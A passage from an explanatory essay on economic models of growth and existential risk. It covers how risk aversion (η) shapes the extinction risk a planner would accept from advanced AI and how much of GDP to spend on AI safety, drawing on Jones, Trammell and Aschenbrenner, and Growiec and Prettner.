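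With η below 1, catastrophe is certain at any growth rate, and growth can bring it sooner. If η is 0.5 and the other parameters are unchanged, the hazard rate settles at 0.5% a year, and civilisation lasts about 200 years on average. If all technological progress stopped now, the hazard rate would stay at today's 0.1% a year, and civilisation would last about 1,000 years on average.

The benefits of faster growth also depend on safety keeping up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case where safety improves on a fixed timetable that faster growth cannot change. Survival is possible if technology grows slowly enough, but a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain. Readers raised a similar worry about timing in the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 post that announced the first draft. One pointed out that faster growth seemed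 to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years of a simulation. Another agreed that if AI causes a crisis within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits never arrive.

### When invention itself is dangerous

The discussion also covered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of which could destroy civilisation. On this view, faster growth means drawing the same balls sooner, so it should not affect the odds, and a society that stops drawing should be nearly safe. One reply was that most of the present danger comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles and an unstable climate. Using guessed numbers, if the current risk were 1% a century, stopping growth might lower it only to 0.8%.

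Trammell and Aschenbrenner model dangerous invention with a hazard rate that depends on the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, as in Jones's roulette model, doubling the speed doubles the annual risk but halves the time needed for the same progress, so total risk stays the same. Without a planner, acceleration lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1.

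A planner who has begun to sacrifice consumption responds to faster progress with more safety, so a brief acceleration lowers total risk over a wider range:

ζ < 1 + b/(η − 1)

When b is 2, the limit is 5 if η is 1.5, 3 if η is 2, and 2 if η is 3. Here a higher η makes it harder for faster growth to reduce risk. When η is high, each cut in consumption hurts much more than the last, so the planner responds to the extra danger by giving up only a little more consumption.

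This result relies on safety measures that protect against several experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens can do that, but a laboratory's safety equipment protects only that laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that acceleration would probably not tend to lower risk in some other plausible models.

The December 2025 version puts more emphasis on the growth rate that minimises total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now write that this rate is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that below it society faces no tradeoff between consumption and safety. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business site, quotes their reasoning. If annual risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth raises the total risk from invention, and the safest growth rate can be finite. That rate remains above zero as long as existing technology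 poses any risk. Growth above the safest rate does increase risk, so 2PM goes too far in concluding that caution should never mean slowing down.

### A world without a planner

All the results for η assume that one planner chooses how much risk the world takes. Commenting on the early draft, Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks, objected that this assumption removes nearly all of the problem. A global planner would build no nuclear weapons, but governments build them because they fear one another, and they may keep doing so however rich they become.

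Thorstad adds that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the cost to others. Even large countries bear only a fraction of the loss from a global catastrophe. Suppose every country has 5% of the world's population and counts only the harm to its own people. In a rough calculation that uses the 2024 model but is not in the paper, the hazard rate then rises to about 1.6% a year around 2160, and the probability of survival drops from 65% to about 2%. Survival still requires an η above 1, and the hazard rate still falls just as fast in the long run, but by then catastrophe has very probably happened.

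Countries and companies may also increase the risk deliberately to get ahead of their rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off if AGI is reached. Giving each firm more resources speeds up the race, and whether it also makes the outcome safer depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Greater wealth therefore does not necessarily increase safety, whatever the value of η.

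Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their results. They cite Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that slower growth would lower total risk only if policy failures were severe and lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth eventually brings. They do not estimate how severe the failures are, but call for more research on them.

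## How much AI extinction risk to accept, and how much to spend against it

The models of long-run survival follow technology over centuries, but advanced AI may require a choice much sooner. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much extinction risk a planner should accept in return for very fast growth. In 2025, Jones took the development of AI as given and asked how much society should pay to make it safer. Eta very strongly affects how much risk a planner accepts, but has only a small effect on safety spending today.

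### When to switch AI off

In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, society can run an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption per person grows at rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. Growth stops when society switches the AI off. To keep the problem simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. The planner then chooses T to maximise

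e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the probability of survival, and the second is the utility of the survivors. Another year of AI adds g × u′(c) × c to the survivors' utility through growth, and costs δ × u(c) through the risk of losing everything. The planner should stop when the two are equal. Dividing both by u′(c) × c gives the stopping rule:

v(c*) = g/δ

Suppose g is 10% and δ is 1%, so g/δ is 10. If v is 6 today, the planner runs the AI until v reaches 10.

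| η | Years of AI use | Consumption relative to today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If δ is 2%, the ratio is only 5. Since v is already above that, the planner never switches the AI on. Whatever the value of η, the planner uses the AI only if the risk is below g/6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up", so the log planner could easily run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

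The refusal at 2% also depends on the estimate of v. If v is 4 today, the planner uses the AI for 10 years with η = 1, for just under 2 years with η = 2, and for 1 year with η = 3. (These figures follow from the stopping rule and are not in the paper.)

Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble, because v is lower for them. With a δ of 2%, someone with half the average American's consumption has a v of 5.3 if η is 1, so they refuse the gamble, but a v of 2.5 if η is 2, so they accept it. A higher η makes people less cautious if their income is below the level at which v equals 6.

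The model has no growth at all without AI, which exaggerates the benefit of using it. An extension of Jones's model, published as an online post for readers outside economics, adds ordinary growth of 2% a year and spreads the risk over time. With η at 1.01, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. For log utility, the post's assumptions lead to the rule

v(c*) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ

where g₀ is ordinary growth and ρ is the discount rate. With g at 10% and δ at 1%, the planner uses AI for 15 years if ρ is 4% and never if ρ is 1%. A planner with η = 2 doesn't use it at either discount rate.

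The post also considers a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. The pause raises welfare only if η is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. One likely reason is that a planner with a high η would use the AI so briefly that making it slightly safer adds little welfare, while the pause still delays the growth.

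### A single gamble

In the second model, the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year forever instead of 2%. The risk cutoff is the largest one-time probability of extinction at which the planner would still adopt AI:

risk cutoff = 1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future if AI is safe)

Jones also calculates the cutoff for an AI that immediately delivers infinite consumption, and for one that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year.

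| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

With η = 3, even infinite consumption justifies an extinction risk of at most 2.6%. Utility is 6 today and cannot exceed 6.5, and ordinary growth will close most of that gap without AI. Averaged over the discounted future, utility without AI is 97.4% of the maximum. Infinite consumption can add only the remaining 2.6%, so it cannot justify a greater risk. With η = 2, the limit is 7.1%.

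When η is 1 or less, utility has no maximum, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses an η above 1.

These cutoffs come from the 2023 working paper. In slides from August 2025, Jones gives a cutoff of 2% or less for η of 2 or 3, which is stricter than the 4.9% in the table.

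### When AI also lengthens lives

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The ceiling on utility does not limit this benefit, because people gain years of life instead of more consumption in each year. The planner's discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant stream of utility worth a third more. That gain justifies a 25% risk of extinction, whatever the value of η.

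We can isolate this effect by supposing that AI halves mortality but leaves growth at 2%. The cutoff is then about 28% with log utility, 26% with η = 2 and 25% with η = 3. An η of 2 or 3 therefore implies great caution only if AI's benefits are mainly higher consumption.

Part of this gain comes from a larger population, since the birth rate stays the same while fewer people die. To show that permanently faster population growth isn't essential, Jones gives an example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. Doubling everyone's lifespan there doubles the eventual population, and the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 50%.

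With η = 2, discounting the future less lowers the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% if mortality stays the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. But if AI halves mortality, discounting less raises this cutoff to more than 90%, even with η = 3.

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) objects that an AI able to double lifespans could surely change the birth rate too. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the accepted risk is 52%, compared with 30% in the original model. It falls to 36% if the planner values population logarithmically, and to 8% with a more sharply curved function. The 36% is doubtful because harsimony sets the initial population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the model gives no value to the people alive today and counts only population growth.

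### Extending eta to extreme wealth

Estimates of η come from people with ordinary incomes, but growth of 10% a year would multiply consumption about 22,000 times in a century. Infinite consumption is even further from anything economists have observed. The VSL evidence puts utility today at 6, but there is no evidence for the upper limit of 7, which comes from assuming that η stays at 2 however rich people become.

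Small changes in the ceiling have large effects on the risk cutoff. If AI delivered infinite consumption and raised the ceiling by 10%, from 7 to 7.7, the cutoff for η = 2 would rise from 7% to 16%. Doubling the ceiling would raise it to 54%.

New goods could raise the ceiling in this way. Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* models the earlier idea that no quantity of old goods can make up for some new ones. The ceiling is L/(η − 1), where L measures the range of products that are poor substitutes for one another. A smartphone might increase L, but a larger loaf of bread does not. If L keeps growing along with consumption, utility can grow without limit even when η is above 1.

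This would make AI's growth more valuable and justify more risk. Societies would also increase safety spending less as they got richer, because they would have more things to enjoy. Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper in which Trammell argues that standard models overstate how far growth will shift spending away from consumption. In the talk, Trammell adds that people who care most about the long-run future might want to slow the arrival of new products for a while. But some of the new goods would arrive without AI, so only the additional ones are a reason to accept the risk.

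Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions whether η is above 1. In the conference slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari takes the income elasticity of the VSL to be between 0.5 and 1, which implies an η of about 0.3 to 0.8. At those values, utility has no upper limit, and the planner would accept almost any risk for infinite consumption. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt that we can infer attitudes to extinction from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

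Lashkari also asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Growiec and Prettner suggest an evolutionary reason why people might treat extinction as worse, which is that a population can recover from separate deaths but not from everyone dying at once. If a planner in the first model counts extinction as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, the expected loss from running the AI doubles. The planner then never switches it on, even at a risk of 1% a year, whatever η is.

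Uncertainty about δ can have the same effect. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means preparing for the worst of several plausible probabilities. A planner who cannot tell whether δ is 1% or 2% would act as if it were 2%, and so would leave the AI off at all three values of η.

### Why other estimates are much stricter

Growiec and Prettner compare a future of 30% growth after an AI takeover with one of 1.75% growth and no AI risk. With a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts a one-time extinction risk of up to 45% if η is 1, 0.28% if η is 1.5, and about 0.001% if η is 2. If η is 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty, because utility in the future with AI grows faster than the planner discounts it, which gives that future infinite value.

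The cutoffs for η above 1 are far lower than Jones's, mainly because Growiec and Prettner place a higher value on life. Their results imply that life is no better than death when consumption is about 1/47,000 of today's level, or $1 a year if people now consume $47,000. With η = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with about 2 to 6 in VSL-based estimates. The last column below repeats their calculation with v set to 6.

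| η | Accepted risk in Growiec and Prettner | Implied v today | Accepted risk if v is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

When v is 6, raising η from 1 to 2 still makes the planner much more cautious, but it cuts the accepted risk by a factor of about 8 instead of about 40,000. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with a realistic η would reject AI unless it were almost completely safe. That conclusion depends on a value of life far above any inferred from people's choices.

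Another case is an AI that is safe at first but certain to cause extinction later. The planner would adopt it only if extinction came at least 42 years after the takeover with η = 1, 196 years with η = 1.5, or 379 years with η = 2. The last two figures are so high because of the same calibration.

The people who decide how much AI risk to accept may have a lower η than the public. Growiec and Prettner expect these to be a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, whose careers they think suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk. In discussing why a planner with log utility would accept a 33% risk, Jones likewise wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse".

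For society as a whole, even an η of 1 can imply a very high willingness to pay for safety. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner with log utility (η = 1) would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This figure assumes the money removes the risk completely.

### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones acknowledges that this may not have been the right amount, and builds a model to calculate how much people should spend to reduce the risk from AI, allowing for the possibility that the spending may achieve little.

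A person divides their income between consumption and safety over a period of about ten years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. The best share of income to spend on safety, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in extinction risk from a 1% rise in spending. Risk is the probability of extinction that remains after the spending. The value of life is the discounted value of a person's remaining years, divided by one year's consumption. Jones considers 0.01, 1% and 180 to be low values for these three factors. Their product is 1.8%, so even low values imply spending almost 2% of GDP.

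In the full model, the effectiveness of safety spending depends on how much people spend. The risk is 1% without any spending, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP on safety would lower the risk to 0.75%. For a person who places no value on future generations, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones keeps η at 2 throughout the paper, including in the simulations. We can find the effect of other values by re-solving his equation for the best level of spending, with everything else, including the value of life, at baseline. The last two rows of the table give the results, and the other rows come from the paper.

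| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count as much as another population of today's size | 29.5% |
| η = 1 | 18.0% |
| η = 3 | 14.2% |

A higher η slightly lowers spending, because each further cut in consumption hurts more. Giving up 15.8% of consumption makes another dollar of consumption worth 19% more if η is 1, 41% more if η is 2, and 68% more if η is 3. The other parameters affect spending much more. The decision to spend anything at all doesn't depend on η, because consumption is still at its full level when the first dollar is spent.

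Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the share of the risk it can remove, the value of life and the length of the period. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. This share was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk range up to 10% instead of 2%, the average rose to 20.7%.

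Effectiveness has the least evidence behind it of any factor. Lashkari puts question marks beside the value of 0.01 and asks what the investment would consist of. Many proposals for making AI safer would also change how quickly companies develop it, so society may not be able to choose its safety spending separately from its use of AI. The baseline share is also about 16 times current US investment in AI, which Lashkari puts at roughly 1% of GDP, and it is hard to know how safety researchers could use so much money. In the 2025 slides, Jones concludes more modestly that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. By comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

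Once people are rich enough, a higher η raises safety spending instead of lowering it. Suppose incomes double, the value of remaining life rises in line with v from a starting point of 6, and a given share of GDP still buys the same reduction in risk. The best share of GDP to spend on safety then rises to about 19% with η = 1, 24% with η = 2 and 28% with η = 3. The best share with η = 2 exceeds the best share with η = 1 once incomes have risen by about 23%. That takes about ten years at 2% growth, but only about two if AI raises growth to 10%.
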